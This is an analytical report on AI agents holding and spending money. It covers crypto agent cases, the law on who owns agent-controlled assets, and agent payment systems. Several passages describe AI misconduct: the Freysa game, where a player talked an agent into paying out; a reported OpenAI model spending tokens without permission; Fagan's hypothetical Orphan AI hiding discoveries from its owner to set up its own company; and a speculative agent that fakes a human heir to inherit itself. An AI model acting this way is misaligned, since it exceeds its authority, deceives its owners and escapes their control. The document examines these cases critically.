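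No court ruled on any of this, because the parties settled. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that Walters said the team had handed over its remaining treasury and available funds. He called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project couldn't afford to fight it. He also announced that the token was dead, the foundation was winding down and he would never launch another token linked to Eliza. Castro (2026), in *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement*, found no settlement terms in public filings as of 5 August, so the only account of them comes from Walters.

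The treasury may not have contained much by then. A project log by ElizaOS (2026), dated 12 April, records Walters saying that Eliza Labs was shutting down because the market had worsened, the company had missed its revenue targets and the treasury was heading towards zero. The lawsuit may have ended the project, but the project was already failing at least several days earlier. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* valued all the tokens at about $305,000 in August, a fall of more than 99.9% from the peak.

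Walters said in his defense that he once had $25 million in his wallet and "ran it to 0" instead of selling to his followers. If true, this counts against the idea that he personally ran a pump-and-dump scheme. But Castro points out that the insider-trading allegations mainly concern other people's wallets, and that the settlement doesn't resolve whether Walters or people close to him profited.

Judging by how the project ended, humans probably had the final say throughout, even if the software did some trading. Walters announced that the company was closing, and the team gave away the treasury to settle a lawsuit. In the reports, the AI has no part in either decision. If it had governed the fund, it would have had to agree to both decisions, or someone would have had to overrule it.

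### Lobstar Wilde

Lobstar Wilde is probably the best example of an agent that could actually spend money. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built it as a personal project. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash, he says he kept the agent away from money for weeks, got bored, and then gave it an X account, access to trading software and a wallet containing $50,000. He told it to be itself and have fun. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports a more specific goal of turning the $50,000 into $1 million.

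The agent attracted thousands of followers within hours of getting its X account, and strangers created a memecoin in its name. It came to hold a large amount of this coin. In February 2026 an X user asked it for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, supposedly to pay for his uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent sent him all of the memecoin it held.

Reports differ on how much the tokens were worth. SolanaFloor gives $441,000 and Pash's headline gives $450,000, but Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* values them at $250,000 at the time of the transfer and above $420,000 later. The recipient sold them for about $40,000, or about 16% of the lowest reported value, because there were too few buyers.

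If the story is true, Lobstar Wilde had much more freedom to spend than Truth Terminal, whose creator approved its posts and managed its wallet. Pash had supplied the wallet and could presumably have emptied it or switched the agent off at any time before the transfer. But he evidently wasn't approving each payment and couldn't reverse one afterwards, so he couldn't prevent or undo a single fast mistake. A cap of, say, $1,000 per payment would have prevented nearly all of the loss while barely limiting the agent's freedom to do what Pash had asked.

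The incident also shows that an agent can be free to spend money without being competent at pursuing a goal. The agent does not seem to have intended to give everything it held to help a stranger's uncle. SolanaFloor links the mistake to a reset of the agent's session, which would fit a program that no longer had an accurate record of its wallet balance.

*AI bot’s tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* reports that some people on X suspected the transfer was a publicity stunt rather than an accident, and that the token's price jumped 32% afterwards. The jump is weak evidence of a stunt, since a funny story can push up a memecoin's price whether or not anyone planned it. But anyone who still held some of the token could have gained from the apparent blunder.

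### Botto, Freysa and other cases

Botto, which its organisers call an autonomous AI artist, has had a better outcome. Weiss (2026), writing in Fortune, reports that it has made millions by selling its art as NFTs, which are blockchain tokens that each represent a particular item, such as a digital picture. A DAO manages Botto, and the DAO's token holders govern the sales. The software makes the pictures but humans make the commercial decisions, so Botto is autonomous mainly in producing its art.

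Botto at least sells something people may want for its own sake, although the story of an AI artist is presumably part of what buyers pay for. It also shows that an arrangement can last for years even when the agent has little say over the money. Weiss had first reported on the project three years earlier. He is generally sceptical of DAOs because he thinks people are messy and technology can't fix that.

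Freysa was a 2024 game in which an AI agent guarded a prize pool until a player persuaded it to pay out. The agent's decision moved money, which no one has shown for Marc AIndreessen. But the agent could decide only whether to release the prize, and the organisers had set up the pool for someone to win, so it would be misleading to count Freysa among the accidents. The game does suggest that an agent's instructions are poor protection if strangers can argue with the agent for as long as they like.

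AIXBT, another crypto agent, lost funds to a thief in March 2025. The theft is weak evidence about how independent the agent was, because people who manage their own wallets get robbed too. Whichever person or company owned the funds bore the loss.

At least one other lawsuit closely resembles the one over ai16z. ABA Journal describes a class action over a token called ZEREBRO, whose buyers allege that the advertised technology was missing and that the defendants left with millions of dollars as the price collapsed. As in the ai16z lawsuit, these claims are allegations. A rather different case emerged in October 2026, when Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that an internal OpenAI model had spent test tokens of little real value without permission.

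### What the cases have in common

Most of the money came from attention. People bought ai16z because a famous investor had posted about it, and strangers made a coin for Lobstar Wilde because it was amusing. Botto is a partial exception. Attention can make an agent rich on paper very quickly, but this shows little about whether the agent could earn a steady income from customers who want work done. Experiments that give agents a business to run test that better.

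In each case where the record is clear enough to judge, a human could step in, but this did not reliably protect anyone. The ai16z investors complained that humans had too much control and used it for themselves. In the Lobstar Wilde case, Pash had left the agent too free to make a large payment. A spending limit would have helped him, but not an ai16z investor who believed that insiders were selling against her. She needed a way to hold the humans to account, and had to rely on a lawsuit against a project that had almost run out of money.

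### Why reported cases are a biased sample

Journalists write about agents that make or lose a fortune. Suppose that 10,000 agents have access to money, and that ten make a fortune and ten lose one. If the press covers only those 20, half the reported cases will be gains and half will be losses, although the true rate of each is one in a thousand. Nobody seems to have published a count of all the agents that hold money this way, so the reported cases can show that something is possible but not how common it is.

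Incident databases can inherit this problem. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's entry on Lobstar Wilde, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), values the loss at $441,000 and doesn't mention that the recipient got about $40,000. Adding up the losses in such entries would give a total far above what anyone could have obtained.

Incentives also bias what people claim about autonomy. While a token is rising, its promoters gain by saying that an AI is in charge, because that distinguishes it from thousands of other tokens. After it collapses, investors who want compensation need to find a responsible human, so they gain by arguing that the AI was never in control. But after an embarrassing mistake, the person who set up the agent may prefer to blame the software.

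Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight than other statements. One example is ai16z's early admission that its agents were running on developers' machines. Pash's account of Lobstar Wilde is harder to assess. He admits to giving an agent $50,000 and very little supervision, which doesn't flatter him, but the story also made his agent famous.

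## Legal analysis: who owns what an AI agent controls

A court can only order a legal person to pay, so the plaintiff in the ai16z lawsuit had to look for people and companies behind the software. This process is called attribution, and lawyers also use it to work out who owns the money an AI agent controls.

### How attribution works

Suppose a café owner connects an AI agent to her business account and asks it to keep the café stocked. The agent orders 2,000 cups instead of 200 and pays $900 for them.

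The owner clearly paid the $900, since the money was hers and she gave the software access to it. The contract is between her and the seller, because software can't be a party to a contract and the seller received an order in the café's name. She might escape the contract if the seller knew the order was a mistake, but not merely because her software placed it.

Suppose the agent also posts a false accusation about a rival supplier, who loses customers. To hold someone liable for this harm, the supplier has to prove more than the cup seller does. He might blame the owner for careless instructions or poor supervision, or the developer for a defective product, and a court could hold both responsible. *Superintelligence and Law* notes how hard it is to hold a founder vicariously liable for autonomous agents.

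The agent's earnings also belong to a human or company. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes AI as property under current law, with no rights or duties of its own. Property can't own anything, so if the agent made $300 by reselling the spare cups, the money would belong to the café owner.

At least one company has tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. The sum was small and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but most lawyers would probably have predicted the outcome.

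### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agreement creates duties on both sides. The agent has to be loyal, for example, and the principal usually has to cover the agent's expenses. Software can't agree to anything or owe anyone loyalty. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, therefore treats a program as an instrument of the person using it, even when it malfunctions unexpectedly.

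The difference matters most when the software exceeds its instructions. If a human buyer does this, the principal can sometimes reject the deal as unauthorised, and can sue the buyer for any losses. The café owner has a weaker case for rejecting the deal, and nobody to sue except perhaps the developer.

*Operational Agency* finds a closer parallel in Roman law. Slaves had no legal personality, but under a system called the *peculium*, masters were liable for their slaves' business dealings. The extent of that liability depended on what the master had authorised. A modern spending limit protects the owner less, because it caps what the agent can pay but not what the owner can owe. If an agent with a $500 limit agrees to a $5,000 contract, the payment will fail, but the owner may still owe the seller $5,000.

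The position is similar in the United States and England, where the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached the same conclusion about AI systems and liability. Idaho and Utah have gone further and passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person, according to Mentat, an anonymous website. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) lists groups campaigning for AI personhood, including the Sentience Institute. A ban on AI personhood wouldn't obviously affect the arrangements below, because in all of them the legal owner is a human or an organisation.

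### Five ways to hold the money

In the table, the founder is the person who sets up the arrangement and initially runs it. The details vary between jurisdictions.

| Holder | Who has title | Whom those in charge owe duties to | Who could sue them | If the founder dies or goes bankrupt | If the founder changes her mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The founder personally | The founder | Nobody, unless donors attached conditions | Perhaps the donors | Her heirs or creditors take the money | She keeps it |
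| A company | The company | The company | The company, or shareholders on its behalf | Her shares go to her heirs or creditors | As sole shareholder, she can close it and take what is left after its debts |
| A purpose trust | The trustees | The purpose, as the trust deed states it | An enforcer whom the deed or a court appoints | Another trustee takes over | She can't take the money back unless she kept a power to do so |
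| A foundation | The foundation | The foundation and its purpose | Other board members, or a public official | The rest of the board carries on | She usually can't take the money back, but the board may change course |
| A registered DAO | The DAO's company | Often nobody, beyond a duty of good faith | Members, if its rules allow | Her tokens go to her heirs or creditors | She can vote or sell her tokens |

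Nobody can sue in the AI's own name under any of these arrangements. At most, a human with legal standing might sue to protect interests that happen to match the agent's.

Personal holding is the simplest arrangement and gives the agent the least protection. An agent can't legally receive a gift, so if someone sends tokens "to the bot," a court would probably treat whoever controls the wallet as the recipient. If the donor had written that the money was only for the bot's servers, a court might instead decide that this person held it on trust for that purpose and had to return whatever they couldn't use. People who send memecoins to a bot for publicity rarely put such a restriction in writing.

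A company's money is separate from its founder's, but the law also requires humans to control the company. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan 2026) explains that every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person (a human), and that the same rule applies across the United States. Shareholders can sometimes agree unanimously to do without a board, but then they keep control themselves. Arbel (2026) proposes an "A-corp" that humans would own and AIs would run. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* (Rhee 2026) argues that an AI would need legal personality before it could manage a company, and that the owners should keep the power to remove it.

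A trust splits ownership. The trustee has legal title but must use the money for the beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustee doesn't. An AI can't be a beneficiary, since it can't go to court. But many American states let people leave money in trust for the care of a pet, and a person named in the trust can sue a trustee who misuses the money. Where the law allows trusts for non-charitable purposes, a similar trust might pay to keep an AI agent running. English law mostly doesn't allow these trusts, and some US states limit them to 21 years. No court is known to have ruled on one for an AI agent.

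Even a successful purpose trust would protect the purpose rather than the agent's wishes. If the deed says "pay for the agent's servers" and the agent wants to give everything to flood victims, the enforcer has to oppose the agent.

Foundations work in much the same way, except that a foundation is a legal person with no shareholders. If Ayrey's Truth Collective is a properly independent foundation, it could keep Truth Terminal's assets out of his estate. The founder's choice of board matters a great deal, because a board of friends may do whatever the founder asks.

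The last option is a DAO that has registered as a company. Wyoming has allowed this since 2021, and the Marshall Islands passed a similar law in 2022. Wyoming lets members state that an algorithm will manage the company, but the code must be updatable, so somebody or something needs the power to change it. Registration mainly protects the members. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* describes *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), in which a federal court in California found that an unregistered DAO could be a general partnership. Partners are personally liable for a partnership's debts, so people who had bought voting tokens could be liable for the DAO's debts.

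The legal forms that best protect the money from the founder also make it hardest for anyone to simply obey the agent, because trustees and directors have to use their own judgement. Fagan cites work by the law professor Katja Langenbucher arguing that a board which delegates decisions to AI must keep some discretion to overrule it. A trustee who sent every payment the agent proposed without reading the proposals would probably be breaching their duty, even if all the payments turned out well. Fagan expects this constraint to weaken as software improves, since nobody expects an accountant to check a calculator's sums by hand. But deciding what a trust's money is for is different from checking arithmetic, and courts may be slower to let trustees delegate it.

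### Who would win in court, and who decides

This kind of legal analysis is good for predicting who would win a dispute over the money, but it can't show who is actually directing the money.

Suppose two companies have identical paperwork, each with one human director and one AI agent. In the first, the director approves whatever the agent suggests. In the second, the director decides what he wants and rewords his question until the agent recommends it. Legally, the director made the payments in both companies, but the agent has a great deal of influence over the money in the first and almost none in the second.

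Company registers don't show whether the agent or the director makes the decisions. Establishing that requires other evidence, such as a complete log of what the agent proposed, what the director asked it and which payments he refused. The refusals are especially useful, because a director who has never refused anything in a thousand proposals is either deferring to the agent or getting it to propose what he already wanted. His questions might show which.

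### When the holder dies or runs out of money

Suppose a founder has set aside $10,000 for an agent, has no other assets and owes $40,000.

If the $10,000 is in her own account, her creditors can take all of it, even though she always described it as the agent's. They recover 25 cents for each dollar she owes. If she is the sole shareholder of a company that holds the money, the creditors can generally pursue her shares but not the company's account. This may only delay them, because whoever gets the shares may be able to close the company. If she is only the trustee of money that someone else gave, her creditors get nothing from the trust. But if she put her own money into the trust to keep it from her creditors, a court can usually undo the transfer.

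A foundation or company that holds an agent's money protects it from the founder's creditors, but not from people with claims against the foundation or company itself. Walters said that his team had handed over ElizaOS's remaining treasury to settle the lawsuit against it.

If the money is in a bank account and the account holder dies, the bank freezes the account when it learns of the death. The money goes to her heirs once they have the right documents. The heirs can let the agent continue or switch it off, and they owe it nothing.

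Crypto that only the agent's software can move is harder to inherit. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine an heir who has the death certificate, the will and a court order, but nobody to serve them on, while his father's agent keeps trading. He would have legal title to the crypto but not custody of it. The paper is speculative design, a kind of fiction meant to expose problems, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

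Hu and Fangting imagine a technical standard from 2035 that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir, and then describe ways to attack it. Thieves bribe witnesses to report that a living owner is dead. A contract that pays out on someone's death gives the heir a motive for murder. In the last attack, the agent hires people to pass identity checks for it, names the resulting fake human as its heir and so inherits itself. Hu and Fangting conclude that better checks would only lead to better forgeries. This seems too pessimistic about ordinary inheritance, which works tolerably well despite forged wills. However, courts can freeze a bank account while they investigate, and they may be unable to freeze this agent's wallet.

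*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that each agent have a registered owner and a credential that expires. If the owner died and nobody renewed the credential, banks and other participants in the scheme would refuse to deal with the agent. The agent could keep its coins but would have fewer places to spend them. The paper leaves open whether the law should ever recognise an ownerless agent as a person.

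### Companies without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already lets software control a company with no human involved. His argument uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of company whose owners are called members. It works like this:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, under which the company must do whatever a particular program decides.
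3. She puts $10,000 into the company.
4. She resigns, leaving it with no members.

If the LLC survives the fourth step, it still owns the $10,000 and can make contracts and sue. The rulebook makes the program's decisions count as the LLC's. Bayern (2016) calls the result a "memberless" entity. The software would own nothing, because the LLC would hold title. This is why Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, claims only that software can get legal personhood "or at least a very close surrogate of it".

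The obvious problem is the fourth step. Under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves once it has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Fagan points out that the Act's list of rules an operating agreement can't change includes dissolution for fraud, illegality and oppression, but not the 90-day rule. So the agreement could apparently let the company continue without members forever. New York's statute allows 180 days, or another period that the operating agreement sets.

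This is a reasonable reading of the words, but a judge could easily reject it. Both periods seem designed to give a company time to find a new member, for example after its only member dies. New York's rule in particular is about whether the last member's representative agrees to continue the company and take on a member, and a period of a thousand years would make no sense for that decision.

Critics also say that courts would find a way to stop a memberless company even if the statutes allow one. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, replies to suggestions that his reading strays too far from legal experience and that judges will be afraid of robots taking over the world. He has a point that judges are supposed to apply statutes even when the results are strange. But a judge who disliked the result could interpret the 90-day rule as mandatory without inventing a new doctrine.

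Fagan's view is unclear. He calls the LLC the "surer path" to a company without managers and says there is reason to think the law permits it. But elsewhere in the article he writes that such entities are "likely prohibited", and that it is uncertain whether they remain lawful after 90 days. The last statement is probably the fairest summary. Scholars writing for Technical.ly say more confidently that some states already allow an LLC with no human owner.

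Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, went further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), arguing that software could control most types of company in most countries, not only American LLCs. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company that faces a ban in one place can move to another. Places that compete for registration fees have little reason to refuse it. LoPucki considers this dangerous and expects such entities to do best in crime, where having no human to arrest is an advantage.

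No court is known to have ruled on a memberless company of this kind. Such a company might not last long enough for a court to rule on it, because it needs people's cooperation to operate. Someone has to file the annual paperwork, a bank will ask who owns the company before opening an account, and a lawyer will want to know whose instructions she is following. The company could pay people to handle some of these tasks, but any of them might refuse or ask a court to appoint someone to take over the company.

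If Bayern is right and these practical problems turn out to be minor, this route would scale far better than any other. Each company would need a human only once, for perhaps an afternoon, while a trust or an ordinary company needs humans for as long as the agent has money.

### Orphan AI

Fagan's article is mostly about who owns an agent's money when the agent has gone beyond anything its owner intended. He imagines a company called Parent, Inc. that builds an agent called Orphan AI to look for gaps between existing patents, and tells it to generate profit. Orphan AI keeps some of its discoveries to itself. It sets up its own company, Orphan, Inc., and sells medical software based on those discoveries for a large profit.

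Under current law, the agent can't lawfully set up a lasting company without any legal persons behind it, so Fagan asks what should happen if the law changed to allow this. He would give everything to Parent under the doctrine of accession, by which the owner of one thing also gets certain things closely connected to it, such as a cow's calf or the interest on a deposit.

His main reason is economic. Suppose an AI system would be worth 100 to its creator and cost 91 to build. A 10% chance of losing it reduces its expected value to 90, so a creator who foresees that chance won't build it. Fagan thinks giving Parent all the profit, instead of splitting it with Orphan, encourages the most investment.

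Fagan acknowledges that the analogy with calves is imperfect. A calf needs its mother, whereas Orphan AI can operate far from Parent without help. He also quotes David Hume's suggestion that one part of a compound object may matter more because it is more "separate and independent", which would favour Orphan. But it would be odd to reward an agent for hiding discoveries from its owner, and such a rule would give every other agent an incentive to do the same, if agents respond to incentives at all.

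The rule changes when nobody can trace the agent to an owner. If the agent is on a private server that only one firm uses, Fagan would give it to the firm. If it is on a large cloud service, he would give it to the first person to gain decrypted access and take custody of it, much as the law often gives a wild animal to whoever catches it. Where taking custody would cost more than the agent is worth, a government or charity could pay a bounty. Fagan wants to prevent people from disowning their agents on paper to avoid tax while secretly collecting the profits, an idea he takes from the economist Tyler Cowen.

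This part of the proposal is less convincing. Crypto wallets rarely have names on them, so an agent whose owner values privacy looks much like one with no owner. A hacker who breaks into such a wallet could say he thought the agent had no owner. The owner could presumably prove her claim, but by then the hacker might have spent the money. A waiting period before the finder gets title, like those for some lost property, would help, though it would also weaken the incentive to capture ownerless agents.

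### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

In a June 2026 *Financial Times* article, President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed a new type of company that AI agents or robots would run. His deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, has talked of a country with 50 million people and perhaps 500 million AI agents, all paying Argentine tax.

Argentina's bill on AI-run companies went to Congress on 29 May as part of a general reform of company law. Article 14, quoted in Perfil's *Empresas IA sin humanos*, creates the "automated company", which operates through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary business. But CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that it must have a human administrator, who remains responsible for supervising what the AI does. These provisions do not make an AI agent the owner of any assets. The company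 is liable with its own assets for the damage it causes.

Mentat claims that the bill Argentina filed doesn't contain the new type of company, but it seems to describe the wrong bill. It refers to Super RIGI, an investment package that The Next Web (2026) explains is a separate initiative.

The proposal had not become law by early October. Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reported on 11 August that a Senate committee had resumed debate on it, and La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) says that specialists gave the committee differing opinions. Abel's *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (2026) still called it a project on 2 October. A rival bill, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, covers automated companies but includes "human responsibility" in its title.

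The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei in the same newspaper. La Nación (2026) quotes his warning that legal personality is an all-purpose key that would also let AI into the financial, economic and political systems. He pointed out that nobody can send an AI to prison, and thought this could make it reckless.

Milei responded on 18 June in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that if AI-run firms are riskier, their victims have a greater need for a company with assets they can claim. He also accused Harari of inconsistency for saying both that AI can't be punished and that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy. Milei thought an AI facing something like death would be more careful than a human executive facing prison.

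Milei is right that a company with assets is better for victims than anonymous software with no owner. But it may be worse for them than the present position, in which they can pursue whoever runs the software. Perfil makes this objection using Sturzenegger's example of a Danish firm that looks after old people with robots. If the robots did $5 million of harm and the company had only $100,000, the families would have to share that unless they could also win a case against the human administrator or someone else. Perfil adds that Emiliano Kargieman, an entrepreneur whose work may have inspired the idea, had recommended insurance, an off switch and a human committee with joint liability, and that the bill includes none of them.

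The argument about bankruptcy is weaker. A firm that wants above all to avoid bankruptcy has reason to be careful while it is doing well. When it is close to failing, it has reason to hide losses or gamble, because it has little left to lose. Human managers sometimes do this too, but the risk of prison gives them a reason not to.

### Delaware's proposed test

Delaware officials have proposed a trial that addresses some of these problems. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. At the agent's direction, the company could own and sell property, take on debts and sue. Its single member, a person or an organisation, would have to keep it adequately funded or lose protection from its debts. The company would have to log its activities and tell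 everyone it dealt with that it was part of a test.

A committee would decide which companies to admit, and officials could suspend any of them. The scheme would exclude banking and expire after 30 months. Both authors have a stake in it, since John Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would sit on the committee. Legislators will probably not see a bill until 2027.

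The funding requirement answers part of Perfil's objection to the Argentine bill, though "adequately" will be hard to define for a business with no track record. The software would have formal authority to run the company, as in an algorithmically managed Wyoming DAO, and wouldn't depend on a director who usually agrees with it. But the company would still have a human or an organisation as its member, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez don't explain whether the member could replace the agent after a disagreement.

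## Observed use: payment systems that let agents spend

Payment firms already let AI agents spend from accounts that people and ordinary companies own, though companies run by agents are still mostly proposals. Visa, which studied these payments with the data firm Artemis, divides them into two groups. In "macro commerce", an agent shops for a person, for example by booking a flight, and the payment looks like any other online purchase. In "micro commerce", one program pays another, usually well under a dollar, for something small such as a database query or a few seconds of computing time.

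Cards suit larger purchases because shops already accept them, but they work badly for tiny payments because card fees usually include a fixed amount. If that amount were 30 cents, a one-cent query would cost 31 cents. A stablecoin transfer can now cost a fraction of a cent.

### Buying headphones with a card

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. A user can ask ChatGPT to buy something, such as headphones for under $150. The wallet works through personal agents that OpenAI calls dots. At launch, it was available only to adults in the US who subscribed to ChatGPT Pro and had a US-issued card.

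The user's bank checked her identity when she opened her account. She adds her card to the wallet once. The bank may ask her to verify the card at that point, according to Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card*.

The agent finds a pair for $139 and prepares the shop's checkout page. She sees the shop, item, total and card, and approves the purchase with her face or fingerprint before any money moves. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), neither the agent nor the shop gets the real number, so a hacker who broke into either wouldn't find it.

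Her approval also creates a record of what she authorised, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. If the agent orders two pairs of headphones, she can compare the order with that record. She also keeps the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective pair.

Accounts differ on whether she can set a spending limit. Business Today writes that users can, but the same article says they must approve every purchase. The Paypers reports that OpenAI expects to add spending limits, permitted categories and time periods later. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says the wallet requires a security check for every purchase. The wallet therefore probably had no standing limit at launch, and spending was probably limited only by the woman's willingness to approve each purchase.

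Each approval covers one purchase, so she has very little to revoke and can stop the agent by declining the next request. Once she has approved a purchase, she depends on the shop's returns policy or a dispute through her bank.

ChatGPT Wallet uses the most restrictive arrangement, in which a person approves each payment. The agent has some discretion over which headphones to propose, for example, but no authority to buy them. In 2024, the creator of the bot Truth Terminal gave it about as much freedom over its posts.

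### Cards with standing permission

Other card programmes are designed to let agents spend more freely. In June 2026 Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership under which a user could set spending caps, restrict the agent to certain merchants and choose when it must ask for approval. With an approval threshold of $50, for example, an agent could reorder $12 of paper towels without asking, but would have to ask before buying headphones that cost more than $50. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that Visa ties each payment token to a specific agent. The user could then presumably cancel one agent's token without replacing their card.

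Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) adds that Visa handles fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks, in which a bank takes a disputed payment back from a merchant. Visa and OpenAI also hope agents will eventually pay business invoices this way.

In principle, an agent could use any of Visa's more than 175 million merchant locations. However, Global News reports that agents may use customers' cards only at merchants OpenAI approves, and that the test version will include human oversight.

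Stripe offers businesses single-use virtual cards for their agents, along with spending controls and transaction monitoring (*Giving agents the ability to pay*). Mastercard has its own agent programme, and the Spanish bank Santander carried out a live agent payment in March 2026. Because the Santander payment moved real money, it is better evidence than a simulation that the technology works, but one payment doesn't show that customers want it.

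OpenAI's previous attempt is a reason for caution about demand. Instant Checkout, which it announced in late 2025, also let people buy things through ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reports that it made many errors, that few merchants adopted it because of the fee, and that OpenAI retired it in March 2026. The fee was 4%, or $5.56 on a $139 pair of headphones. OpenAI doesn't charge transaction fees for ChatGPT Wallet, so merchants no longer have that reason to refuse, but the wallet could still make similar errors.

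### Buying data with a stablecoin

The most widely used system for tiny payments is x402, a protocol (a shared set of technical rules) that launched in May 2025. Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed it, and the Linux Foundation now oversees it. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a message that the web's engineers set aside in 1997 for a payment system that was never introduced.

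A market researcher's agent might use it to look up a figure in a database that charges a tenth of a cent, the price in an example from *When Machines Pay Machines*. The purchase takes five steps:

1. The agent asks the seller's server for the figure.
2. The server replies with the 402 message and the price.
3. The agent signs a stablecoin payment of $0.001.
4. The agent repeats its request, this time with proof of payment.
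5. The server sends the figure.

The agent doesn't open an account with the seller or wait for anyone to approve the payment. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reports that Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, considers avoiding these steps the purpose of the design, because they slow software down. The researcher probably had to identify herself to an exchange when she bought the stablecoins, but the seller sees only a wallet address.

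People authorize an agent to spend mainly by giving it money. *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*, from wallstreet-online, explains that developers give an agent a budget and it then buys what it needs. Coinbase launched agentic wallets for this kind of use in February 2026. If a researcher puts $20 into one, her agent can make 20,000 purchases at a tenth of a cent each before it has to stop, so the balance limits its spending even if she sets no other limit.

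The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), a rival system from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, makes the spending limit more explicit. Dune, a data company that sells through MPP, describes "sessions" in which an agent authorises a maximum in advance and then makes many small payments without a separate blockchain transaction for each.

Many wallets still require a human to approve each transfer. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* identifies this as a major obstacle. If the researcher earns $20 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each approval, her time costs about 17 cents per purchase, or 170 times the price of the figure. Approving each payment makes sense for headphones but makes buying data this way pointless.

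The blockchain keeps a permanent public record of the two addresses, the amount and the time. Unlike the record in ChatGPT Wallet, it doesn't show what the researcher asked for. She can revoke the agent's permission by moving the remaining money elsewhere and adding no more, unless she chose a wallet whose key no human holds. She can't reverse payments the agent has already made.

Some sellers also need stablecoins because they would struggle to accept cards. a16z crypto's *Agents are starting to operate real systems* describes "headless" merchants that consist of a server and a price list, with no website and sometimes no legal entity. A card processor takes on some of a merchant's risk, and it has little information for judging that risk with a seller like this.

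### How much agents buy

Neither OpenAI nor the card networks seem to have published a count of card purchases by agents. OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but very few of them can use the wallet yet. Almost all the data on volume is therefore about stablecoins, whose transactions anyone can read on a public blockchain.

Estimates of the total differ. Keyrock, a crypto investment firm that worked with Coinbase and Tempo, counted $73 million in payments between machines, according to MEXC's *Crypto-enabled AI agents drive a maturing ecosystem, report finds*. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, found $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains. Visa and Artemis removed the tests and self-dealing they identified, which left $15.0 million. The averages in the table are the total value divided by the number of payments.

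| Source | What it counts | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEXC, on Keyrock's study | Payments between machines, May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | $0.41 |
| Hodge | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon, published September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $0.26 |
| Visa | x402 without identified tests and self-dealing, May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | $0.14 |
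| Visa | MPP in its first few weeks, from mid-March 2026 | 115,000 | $25,000 | $0.22 |

Visa's article says the average payment on both systems is "a fraction of a cent", which can't be right if its totals are. Visa may have meant the typical payment. Most x402 payments are tiny, but a few larger ones account for most of the money. For example, if an agent makes 99 payments of one cent and one of $20, the average is 21 cents and the $20 payment makes up 95% of the value. This is close to the real pattern, since Chainalysis found that payments above $1 made up 95% of the value, according to crypto.news.

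The latest large count comes from a Chainalysis report covering the 16 months to September 2026. *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, a Turkish news summary, reports more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, the blockchain where much of the activity takes place. Over 87% of the payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. The agents bought data, search results, code reviews and answers from AI models. According to the summary, the total does not show how many users there were or how much they spent.

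CryptoSlate reports that the monthly value of x402 payments fell 77%, from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, but the number of payments recovered from a low in February to 2.89 million in May. It gives an average payment of $0.52 for May, although dividing its total value by its number of payments gives $0.41.

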